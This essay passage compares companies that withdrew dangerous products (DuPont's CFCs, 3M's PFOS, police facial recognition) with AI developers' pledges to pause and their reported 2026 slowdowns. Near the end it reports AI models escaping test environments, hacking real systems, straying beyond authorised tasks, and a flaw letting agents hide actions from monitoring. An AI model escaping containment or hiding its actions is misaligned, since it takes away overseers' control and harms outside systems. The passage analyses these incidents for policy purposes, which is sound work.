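In 1928 Midgley and his colleagues found that another group of chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), could serve as a refrigerant that was neither poisonous nor flammable. DuPont sold them under the name Freon. By the mid-1970s the company had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). Manufacturers also used CFCs in aerosol sprays, in insulating foam and to clean electronic parts.

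In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont argued that this was unproven, but it promised in newspaper advertisements and before Congress to stop making CFCs if good evidence showed they harmed health.

One of DuPont's customers, the consumer products company Johnson Wax, acted first, announcing in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Others followed, and in 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most aerosol uses. European producers kept selling CFCs for aerosols, and Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American manufacturers lost 20 percent of the world market. By the mid-1980s, growing demand for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the fall in aerosol use.

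CFCs were a poor business by the early 1980s. American factories had too much capacity, and real prices didn't rise for more than a decade. DuPont earned only about 3 percent after tax on its CFC sales, according to Smith (1998). It had found several possible substitutes, but those that weren't too toxic cost too much. No customer would pay extra for a substitute while CFCs were legal, so DuPont stopped funding the research.

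In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following year, two DuPont scientists calculated that rising CFC production would significantly reduce ozone under almost every assumption they tested. In September 1986, the company announced its support for international limits.

DuPont could gain from limits that applied to everyone. It expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, and only a few large chemical companies had the skill and money to make them. But as Maxwell and Briscoe explain, that market wouldn't exist unless governments created it. DuPont also wanted to keep European producers from using the treaty to gain an advantage. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required countries to halve CFC production by about the end of the century. According to Smith, DuPont didn't spend as heavily on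 research into substitutes, relative to sales, as it did on research in general until after the treaty.

DuPont still refused to promise a complete halt. In early March 1988, three senators reminded its chairman, Richard Heckert, of the old pledge, and he told them the science didn't justify dramatic cuts. DuPont reversed itself days after an international panel found that ozone had already fallen over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. On 24 March the company said it would aim to phase out the most damaging CFCs entirely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. It set no date, but hoped to have alternatives for refrigeration within five years.

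CFCs brought DuPont $600 million a year, about 2 percent of its sales. The company later wrote that stopping would have "no meaningful impact on our financial results", but it was still making CFCs in 1995, as Smith points out. DuPont said the US government had asked it to continue because owners of existing refrigerators and air conditioners needed CFCs. It had cut production for sale by 75 percent since 1986.

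Countries agreed in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and the United States later moved its own deadline to the end of 1995. The treaty has since halted 99 percent of world production of ozone-depleting substances, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). DuPont had spent more than $500 million on alternatives by 1993 but gained less than it had hoped. Electronics companies, once its most profitable CFC customers, learned to clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning. Congress also taxed the extra profit from CFCs as they became scarce and restricted some substitutes. DuPont also faced competition from Japanese and other foreign companies, which were developing their own substitutes, as the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported in 1988.

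DuPont's managers said they had followed the science and hadn't discussed money in the week they decided to stop. Maxwell and Briscoe think the managers had in effect decided in 1986, largely for commercial reasons. Commercial interest explains well why DuPont preferred a treaty to stopping on its own, but it doesn't explain the timing. CFCs were already unprofitable and substitutes already expensive in the early 1980s, when DuPont was leading the opposition to new rules. The ozone hole made regulation likely, and DuPont then found that it could profit from regulation. That also seems a reasonable explanation of why DuPont didn't act in the 1970s, the question posed in INSEAD's business-school case study *DuPont's Choice* (2026).

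### 3M and the factories that replaced it

The manufacturing company 3M used a chemical called PFOS, and others closely related to it, to make the stain repellent Scotchgard, grease-proof food packaging and firefighting foam. PFOS hardly breaks down at all in nature. 3M made 80 to 90 percent of the world's supply of this family of chemicals, according to ITRC's *PFAS Reductions and Alternative PFAS Formulations*. (PFAS is the name of the much larger group to which they belong, often called "forever chemicals".)

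According to a Minnesota Public Radio timeline (2005), 3M learned in 1997 that the general blood supply contained traces of PFOS, and by 1999 it knew that PFOS was toxic and built up in the body. In March 1999 a 3M scientist, Rich Purdy, resigned, partly because he thought the company hadn't told the EPA everything it had found. On 16 May 2000, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS.

The products 3M phased out brought in about $320 million a year, or 2 percent of its sales. The company expected the phase-out to cost $200 million, according to edie's *Phase-out of POP-like chemical turns spotlight on fluorocarbons*. Its shares rose by nearly 5 percent that day, so investors evidently didn't punish it for stopping.

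*3M and the Withdrawal of PFOS* (Higgins, 2003) gives the most favorable account of the company's motives. Higgins argues that the EPA couldn't realistically have banned PFOS. An appeals court had thrown out the agency's asbestos ban in 1991, even though the agency had spent ten years building a 45,000-page case for it, and the evidence against PFOS was much weaker. 3M had also brought its findings to the EPA before the law clearly required it to. Higgins concludes that the company mainly wanted to do the right thing, and that fear of lawsuits played a smaller part.

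Later evidence weakens his argument. Company documents released in lawsuits show that 3M had found these chemicals in its workers' blood in the 1970s, and in 2006 it paid a $1.5 million penalty for failing to report information to the EPA on time. The EPA (2000) also said the phase-out followed negotiations with 3M, so the company was under some regulatory pressure even if a formal ban was unlikely. Higgins himself notes that PFOS would have gone on accumulating if production had continued, which would have made lawsuits easier to win. A company with this much to fear from future claims could decide to stop out of self-interest.

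3M finished most of its PFOS phase-out by the end of 2002. China's representative at a UN meeting in 2009 said that some Chinese companies began mass production in 2003, after 3M and others stopped, and exported half of what they made. Qian (2009), in *PFOS-related Actions Taken by China*, reports that China had 15 small producers by 2006. By early 2017, China was the only country known to be making PFOS.

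But Chinese production replaced only part of 3M's. Qian describes Chinese output as low, and later estimates put it at a little over 200 tonnes in 2006, compared with several thousand tonnes a year at 3M before the phase-out. Much of the demand moved to other chemicals, including a shorter-chain relative of PFOS that 3M sold. ITRC notes that people know little about the risks of many of these substitutes.

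3M also stopped making PFOA, which DuPont used to produce Teflon. This supply was replaced more quickly, as DuPont opened its own PFOA plant in 2002. The main Western and Japanese producers, including DuPont, gave up PFOA only later, by 2015, under an EPA program that covered eight companies at once.

Regulation eventually reduced the Chinese supply of PFOS too. A UN treaty restricted it in 2009, and China's PFOS emissions fell by 89 percent between 2016 and 2021, according to *Spatiotemporal inventory of PFOS and PFOA in China's air, water and soil*. *Spatiotemporal Trend of PFAS in Estuarine Sediments* reports that China banned it completely from 1 January 2024. So 3M's exit probably reduced the danger, but part of it continued for about twenty years because factories elsewhere kept making PFOS.

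In December 2022, facing about 2,000 lawsuits, 3M announced that it would leave the whole PFAS business, which had sales of about $1.3 billion a year, according to Fortune (2022). The Star Tribune's *3M ends PFAS manufacturing on schedule* confirms that 3M had left by the end of 2025. Even this larger exit covered less than 4 percent of 3M's sales in its last quarter.

### Facial recognition for the police

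IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had plenty of rivals when they stopped selling facial recognition to the police in June 2020. Researchers had known for at least two years that the technology made more mistakes with some groups than others. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, including IBM's and Microsoft's. IBM's program got the sex wrong for about 35 percent of darker-skinned women and less than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men. That summer the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's system, Rekognition, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots.

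None of this stopped sales. The companies acted after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020 and protests spread across the country, but they stopped different things:

- On 8 June IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. This was a halt.
- On 10 June Amazon paused police use of Rekognition for a year, to give Congress time to pass a law. It let organisations that look for missing and trafficked children continue to use it.
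- On 11 June Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until a national law regulated it. It said it had no such customers at the time.

The three companies probably gave up very little. They didn't publish their sales of facial recognition, but these must have been a tiny part of their revenue, and Microsoft had not been selling to the customers it refused. There were also many other suppliers. A US government test in 2019 had covered programs from 99 developers.

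Clearview AI, NEC and other specialist companies kept selling to the police. When Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced his company's decision, he acknowledged that the public might not be well served if responsible companies left the market to those that wouldn't take a stand. In 2023 Clearview told the BBC that it had run nearly a million searches for American police. In 2025 US immigration authorities signed a new contract with it worth several million dollars.

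Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021. Five years after the announcements, Congress still hadn't passed the law that Amazon and Microsoft had said they were waiting for, though some states and cities had made their own rules. IBM's halt was narrower than it sounded. In 2023 it won a contract of about £55 million to build the British government a biometrics system that included facial recognition. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 promise because the software was neither general-purpose nor for mass surveillance.

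### Which conditions recur

| | Substitute available | Share of profit | Rivals | Visible victims | Expected regulation | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Safer experiments | None yet | Many laboratories, hardly any companies | None | Yes | None known |
| Sterile seeds | Patents and contracts | None yet | A few seed companies | None | Possibly | None |
| Leaded gasoline | Yes, other fuel blends | Nearly all of Ethyl's, little of its owners' | None for leaded fuel, because of patents | Factory workers | Yes | None, but Ethyl resumed sales |
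| CFCs | Nearly ready | Probably under 2% (2% of sales) | A handful of large producers | None identified, but a dramatic ozone hole | Yes | Little after the treaty |
| PFOS | For many uses | Small (2% of sales) | Few | None identified | Disputed | Partial, mainly from China |
| Facial recognition | Not needed | Tiny | Dozens | Few known at the time | Yes, but Congress didn't act | Almost complete |

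In every case, the company that stopped, or its owners, had little to lose, and most had something else to sell. Regulators, campaigners or a public scandal also pushed each company toward stopping. Visible victims seem to matter less than one might expect. Leaded gasoline had the clearest victims, but it returned to the market because the inquiry looked for more people harmed in the same way and found none.

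Companies don't stop just because stopping would cost them little. CFCs were never especially important to DuPont, yet it defended them for more than a decade after Molina and Rowland's warning. 3M knew for years before it acted that PFOS was getting into people's blood. Each company decided to stop shortly after the prospect of regulation, lawsuits or public anger made continuing look more expensive.

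Stopping first can be an advantage, but only when firms believe the product will soon be illegal or unpopular. In 1988, DuPont's head of external affairs warned his colleagues that rivals would announce their withdrawal if DuPont didn't, and he wanted his company to get most of the credit. IBM got similar attention when it stopped first in 2020, and Amazon and Microsoft followed within three days. Firms are less likely to expect a ban or a loss of popularity for a technology that customers want more of every year.

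The conditions that make it easy for a firm to stop also differ from those that make stopping effective. IBM could easily give up facial recognition because it was a minor product in a crowded market, and for the same reason its decision hardly affected the supply. 3M's withdrawal from PFOS had much more effect because the company made most of the world's supply.

When Americans gave up CFC aerosols in the 1970s, European companies kept their aerosol business and gained market share. After the Montreal Protocol bound producers in both places, CFC output collapsed. Patents restrained Ethyl's competitors while Ethyl was willing to wait. For biologists, the restraint came largely from government agencies that could withdraw their grants. Where nothing restrained the other suppliers, as with PFOS and facial recognition, some of them kept selling or entered the market.

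### The cases nobody recorded

People remember these six cases because somebody stopped, so the cases can't show how often firms do. For every company that withdrew a dangerous product, dozens may have seen similar evidence and kept selling. A fair test would take all the firms that learned of a serious danger and count how many stopped.

Larger collections have the same problem. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for technologies that someone could have profited from but gave up because of harm to others. The researchers find cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature for examples of restraint, so they can't use the collection to estimate how often people give in to the temptation.

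It does widen the range of examples. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that the group has investigated:

- Geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to counter global warming. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held back even experiments. AI Impacts puts the value forgone at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.
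- Nuclear power, which some countries have rejected, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion and thousands of lives a year.
- Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts estimates that not using them against COVID-19 cost at least 100,000 lives and perhaps as many as a million.

These estimates are rough, and other researchers might reach very different ones. But they suggest that people sometimes give up enormous gains, and that giving them up can do harm. Most of the restraint came from governments, ethics boards and public opposition, so the list is weak evidence of what a company can do alone. AI Impacts counts CFCs only as a plausible case that it hasn't investigated. DuPont may not belong on the list, since it expected to gain from the change.

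The record may also miss many cases of restraint. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that a weapon somebody built is much easier to remember than one that was never built. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked. His examples of restraint include most of the 30 to 40 nuclear weapons programs that countries started or considered, nuclear-powered aircraft, and proposals for bombs hundreds of thousands of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, but he says many still need much more investigation.

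Some of Maas's cases look doubtful as examples of restraint. He attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to buyers who thought gasoline engines more masculine, but weak batteries are a simpler explanation. He accepts that it is often hard to tell why people gave up a technology, and that many did so because of cost or political infighting. Most of his cases of deliberate restraint also involve governments, which can usually survive giving up a weapon more easily than a company can survive losing its product.

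Maas thinks restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to build, made no money during development, and belonged to a single institution. AI companies sell each generation of their models while they work on the next, so those conditions hardly apply to them.

The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013, makes almost the opposite selection, covering dangers that people were slow to act on. It also includes CFCs and leaded gasoline. DuPont looks responsible in an account that begins in 1986, but much less so if the account goes back to 1974. Ethyl's suspension of sales looks like restraint only if the account ends before 1926.

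### Did any firm give up its main business?

None of the companies in these six cases permanently gave up its main source of income. Ethyl came closest, but it stopped for only about a year and had wealthy owners behind it. DuPont and 3M could stop because nearly all of their sales came from other products.

Companies that depended heavily on a dangerous product have behaved differently. Johns-Manville, the biggest American asbestos company, kept selling asbestos until lawsuits drove it to file for bankruptcy in 1982. Boeing kept delivering the 737 MAX after the first crash and stopped only after regulators grounded it. Two examples don't establish a rule, and the historical record is biased here too. A small company that gave up its only product on principle would probably have closed and may have left no records.

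## What have AI companies promised about stopping?

AI companies have made promises about stopping, as DuPont did over CFCs. They made most of these promises before their models were very dangerous. As the models have improved, several companies have made their safeguards depend on what rivals do.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

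The commitment in OpenAI's Charter deals with the problem of rivals replacing a firm that stops better than an ordinary halt does. A firm that drops out leaves its rivals racing each other. OpenAI would instead help a careful leader get further ahead. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues modeled, a bigger lead lets the leader take more precautions.

But OpenAI would have had to decide for itself whether a competitor shared its values. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has called Anthropic's approach to policy "fear-based marketing", according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). He seems unlikely to have chosen Anthropic as the project to assist.

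In 2023, OpenAI still cited the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as part of a structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. Altman's new list of principles, published in April 2026 as *Our principles*, leaves it out. He expected that OpenAI would sometimes need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work", which allows for a pause but doesn't promise one. He also promised to be open about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but didn't explain this omission. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company hadn't formally withdrawn the promise.

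### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted AI models into safety levels, with stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. Level 3, for example, covered models that would make catastrophic misuse substantially more likely, and Anthropic had to protect them well enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal them. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its models improved faster than its safeguards. In a later statement to the British government, it called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

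Anthropic planned to test its models each time their "effective compute" (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) had quadrupled. It aimed to set the tests so that they gave a warning at about a sixth of the dangerous level. For example, if a model would become dangerous at 60 units, the tests would give a warning from 10 units. If a test just below 10 units gave no warning, the next test, just below 40, would give one while Anthropic could still stop in time.

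Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency in which "a clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" was about to cause a global catastrophe. Even then, it would loosen its rules only after consulting governments.

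In October 2024 Anthropic repeated its basic commitment not to train or deploy, without adequate safeguards, models that could cause a catastrophe. But it replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates, because it thought the science of testing couldn't support a precise number. It also wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level without equivalent protection, since Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. SaferAI, which grades companies' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 within a week, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*.

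### The pause becomes conditional

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended the company's general promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps two conditional pledges to delay, both for "highly capable" models, which in AI research means models that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

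- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

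Both pledges fit the race models, in which a firm can be cautious if it is well ahead or trusts its rivals to be careful too. But neither pledge covers a close race with at least one careless rival. Amodei says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so Anthropic may well be in such a race.

Anthropic added a safeguard for when it bases a decision on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report, and Anthropic must analyse how its precautions compare with its rivals'. In a version dated July 2026, Anthropic also wrote that it would "strongly consider pausing" in situations the pledges don't cover. Nobody could show that Anthropic had broken this statement, because it only expresses an attitude.

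### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that it couldn't meet the strictest requirements alone. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, has described a level of security meant to withstand the most capable state hackers and judged it "currently not possible". Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped, and tests often didn't show clearly how risky a model was. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show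 that it was high either.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, gave another reason. A commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes him as saying that the strict rule had produced "wrong incentives" inside the company. Staff knew that if they declared that a model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic would have to either build safeguards that might be impossible or pause. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, likewise observes that the old rule gave the company a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold.

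This seems a real problem, especially when the tests leave so much room for judgment. But Anthropic could have dealt with it by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the line, as Pfizer did with its heart drug, instead of removing most of the consequences of crossing it.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and said the company had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He granted that people could easily have seen the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", like Ulysses sailing past the sirens. In the discussion that followed, he said he had seen voluntary commitments mainly as a way to build support for regulation, and he asked who specifically had promised what to whom.

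One critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind them. He also argued that a promise doesn't commit anyone who can change it at any time. Another critic said that people had made career decisions because of the promise.

The 2023 document supports the critics on what Anthropic promised. Its exception was for something like a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, which is very different from a commercial rival with weaker safeguards. Karnofsky's description fits the 2024 version much better. But he is right that Anthropic kept the power to rewrite the policy. The board could approve a change to the promise whenever it wanted, and only had to consult the Trust first.

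Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. Still, Anthropic changed the rule openly and before it was due to apply. Later in 2026, it slowed some of its work without a rule requiring it to.

### Following a careless rival down

Other companies had made allowances for their rivals before Anthropic rewrote its policy.

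| Company and document | What a rival's conduct can change | Limits on the change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | It must confirm the facts, announce the change, add no meaningful risk overall and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) | Whether Google adopts the framework's measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | None specified |
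| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) | Meta stops development only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe and it can't reduce the risk enough | None specified |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) | Anthropic promises to delay only if it is well ahead or its rivals are careful | Its board and Trust must approve a decision that relies heavily on rivals' risks |

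Meta's clause doesn't mention rivals directly, but if another developer's model can already help a terrorist make a particular weapon, Meta could argue that its own model doesn't uniquely enable making that weapon.

These clauses rest on the familiar argument about replacement, which is sound as far as it goes, but several companies can use it about each other. Suppose that either of two poorly protected models alone would create a 10 percent chance of disaster, and that both together create a 12 percent chance. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds only two points, because the other is already available. Yet if both companies withdrew their models, they would remove the whole 12 percent.

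OpenAI's conditions require it to stay more protective than its rival, so it can't use the clause to become the least careful company in the industry. If every company followed the same rule, none could be the first to relax its safeguards. But a single company without such a rule can start a decline. If its safeguards are weak, the others may lower theirs to just above its level, and if it weakens them again, the others may follow. Each time they follow, the careless company looks less unusual, so customers and regulators have less reason to complain about it.

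A clause can also require a company to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic's second pledge would make it match those of careful competitors, but only if every relevant competitor is careful.

### What Anthropic says about stopping alone

In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, which warned that recursive self-improvement might be close and argued that the world should keep the option to slow or pause frontier AI. According to Fudan University, Anthropic said that a pause by a single company would accomplish much less than a joint one. Anthropic wanted well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to be able to check on each other.

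Three days earlier, Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Critics suspected that the proposal was partly marketing, or an attempt to freeze the competition while Anthropic was doing well. The timing doesn't refute the argument. Restraint by one lab may achieve "much less", but in Gan's model it still achieved about a quarter of the reduction in risk that a common rule would bring.

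In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He added that he believed AI could be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

Unlike the February pledges, this promise doesn't depend on what rivals do. It also fits his reasons for competing. He thinks Anthropic makes the whole industry safer, and that reason would mostly disappear if nobody could build AI safely.

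But Amodei's condition for stopping would be very hard to meet, because evidence that one model was dangerous would show only that Anthropic hadn't made AI safe yet, not that safe AI was impossible. He also named no test that would change his mind, and the people who would have to be persuaded have built their careers and fortunes on the belief that safe AI is possible.

### Does a race to the top also speed up the race?

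Amodei justifies staying in the race by what he calls a "race to the top", in which Anthropic tries to show that a safety practice is workable and then gives other companies a reason to copy it. When recruits say a practice attracted them, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

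There is some evidence that rivals follow when one company adopts a safety policy. Within months of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. California and New York later passed laws requiring companies to publish such frameworks. But a framework is fairly easy to copy, so these examples are weak evidence about whether rivals would copy an expensive pause. Imitation can also lower standards. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, GovAI warned that companies that had modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's might now follow it in weakening them.

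Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026) builds on this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objecting that Anthropic's success encourages its rivals to adopt better safety practices but also to build superintelligence sooner. He thinks even the best current practices are woefully inadequate, so he considers this a bad trade. He also notes that Amodei admits a company can lead on safety from second place.

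Their disagreement depends largely on how much Anthropic has improved its rivals' safety and how much it has sped them up, and nobody has measured either. If a company in second place has nearly as much influence on safety as the leader, Anthropic could slow down a little and keep most of the benefit. Amodei says that a company in second place has less influence, but he doesn't say how much less.

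### What would make a promise to stop believable?

An outsider can rely on a company's promise to stop if it has a trigger that anyone can check, a judge who doesn't work for the company, and serious consequences for breaking it.

| Promise | Trigger | Who decides | Depends on rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | A good chance that a careful rival will succeed within about two years | OpenAI | Yes |
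| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Safety tests at set intervals | Anthropic | No, except in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | A "significant lead", or "strong evidence" that rivals are careful | Anthropic, sometimes with outside reviewers | Yes |
| Amodei's essay, November 2026 | A belief that AI can't be built safely | Anthropic | No |

Anthropic's 2023 promise had by far the clearest trigger for stopping, but Anthropic wrote the tests, graded them and could change the rules afterwards. NASA's managers had similar power over the launch constraint they kept waiving before the Challenger disaster. An outside judge would probably have helped more than better tests, because how people interpret ambiguous results depends a lot on what they want to find.

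Since April 2026, Anthropic's Trust has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. The reviewers can publish their criticisms, but they can't stop a model.

The weakest part of these promises has been the penalty for breaking them. Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month it dropped its general promise to pause, and by late May investors valued it at $965 billion, up from $380 billion in February. Investors had many other reasons to pay more, but there is no sign that the change deterred them. California can now fine a large AI developer up to $1 million for each failure to follow its own published safety framework. That is tiny compared with the cost of delaying a major model, and a company can revise its framework if it explains why. Anthropic also covers its duties under this law in a separate document, so breaking its Responsible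 Scaling Policy wouldn't necessarily lead to a fine.

A larger penalty wouldn't be enough if keeping the promise might ruin the company, because its leaders would then have a strong reason to reinterpret the condition that triggers it. Karnofsky was worried about roughly this. A company could instead promise to delay a model by up to three months if outside evaluators found a specified danger. That would be much less ambitious than Anthropic's promise of 2023, but easier to keep and harder to explain away.

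## What happened when AI companies slowed down in 2026?

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training twice in 2026, first for two weeks and then for 11 days. Anthropic kept a finished model from the public for about four months and later put off pretraining its next one. Meta also delayed a model. All three had strong rivals at the time, so AI companies can evidently stop some kinds of work for a while. It is less clear what the companies lost by slowing down, and how much longer any of them could have done so.

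Several of the slowdowns followed security incidents. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their test environments that summer, and some hacked into real systems while trying to carry out a task.

### What stopped and what carried on

The table lists each restriction separately, so some announcements take up more than one row. Reinforcement learning is the part of later training in which a model learns by attempting tasks.

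| When (2026) | What stopped | What continued | Trigger | Length | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: general release of its Mythos model | Releases of its other models | Anthropic thought Mythos too dangerous for the public | About four months | Amodei, in October |
| Summer | Anthropic: external cybersecurity evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning | Apparently its other training | Came after its models broke into outside systems during tests | Several weeks | Anthropic, on 31 August |
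| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs, other research, work on products | The hack of the AI company Hugging Face, and signs that the next model could be a serious hacking risk | Two weeks | OpenAI, on 18 August |
| August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | The same | Until 28 August | OpenAI |
| By mid-September | Meta: a Muse model | Unclear | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | Mark Zuckerberg |
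| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | Security testing and, apparently, service to customers | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | 11 days | OpenAI |
| From late September | OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The rollout of the earlier GPT-6 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised tasks | Open-ended | The *Wall Street Journal*, from its own reporting |
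| Autumn | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Sales of existing models | Its tools for spotting misuse weren't good enough | Until they improve | Amodei, on 30 November |
| November to January | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | Other research, and sales | A higher safety standard, with no incident | At least six weeks | Anthropic's prospectus and Amodei |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic: use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | Safety work with the new model, other research with older ones | An experiment in limiting recursive self-improvement | 14 days per model | Amodei |

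No company halted development of frontier models. OpenAI came closest to giving up a product by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had no new release date when the *Wall Street Journal* reported the decision on 28 September. But OpenAI had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra that month, so it still had a new flagship to sell.

Meta's delay is the least well documented. ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg mentioned it in September while suggesting that the whole industry didn't need to slow down. He seems to have offered it as evidence that a company can hold back a model on its own when it has a reason to.

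Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Anthropic's Mythos in April, on the same day the company announced it and called it too dangerous for the public.

### OpenAI stops to repair its fences

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI's August pause was a response to the Hugging Face hack and to early evidence that Astra, then its upcoming model, might reach the level of hacking ability that the company's own rules class as "Critical". OpenAI described the pause as a temporary slowing of "the pace of scaling" while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring.

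OpenAI paused only the work that it thought most likely to produce a model it couldn't contain. Smaller training runs, safety evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

The September pause went further, because OpenAI also stopped running its frontier models internally, which left its engineers without their best tools. The press reported the pause in late September, but OpenAI didn't disclose until 23 October that it had ended on 1 October, so an outsider could have thought it lasted a month. It lasted 11 days, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

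OpenAI spent those days testing its own defenses by having teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found ways to get out, move between systems and reach the live internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the agents also discovered a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software relies on. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed training.

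A short pause can evidently do more good than race models that assume a fixed rate of safety progress predict. OpenAI found specific holes within 11 days because it looked for them. It could perhaps have found them while training continued, but an AI model might have used one before anyone closed it.

Outsiders had less information when OpenAI resumed. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and the safety group Redwood Research had examined OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found several other weaknesses, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but as of 22 October they hadn't verified the fixes.

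### Anthropic slows down without an accident

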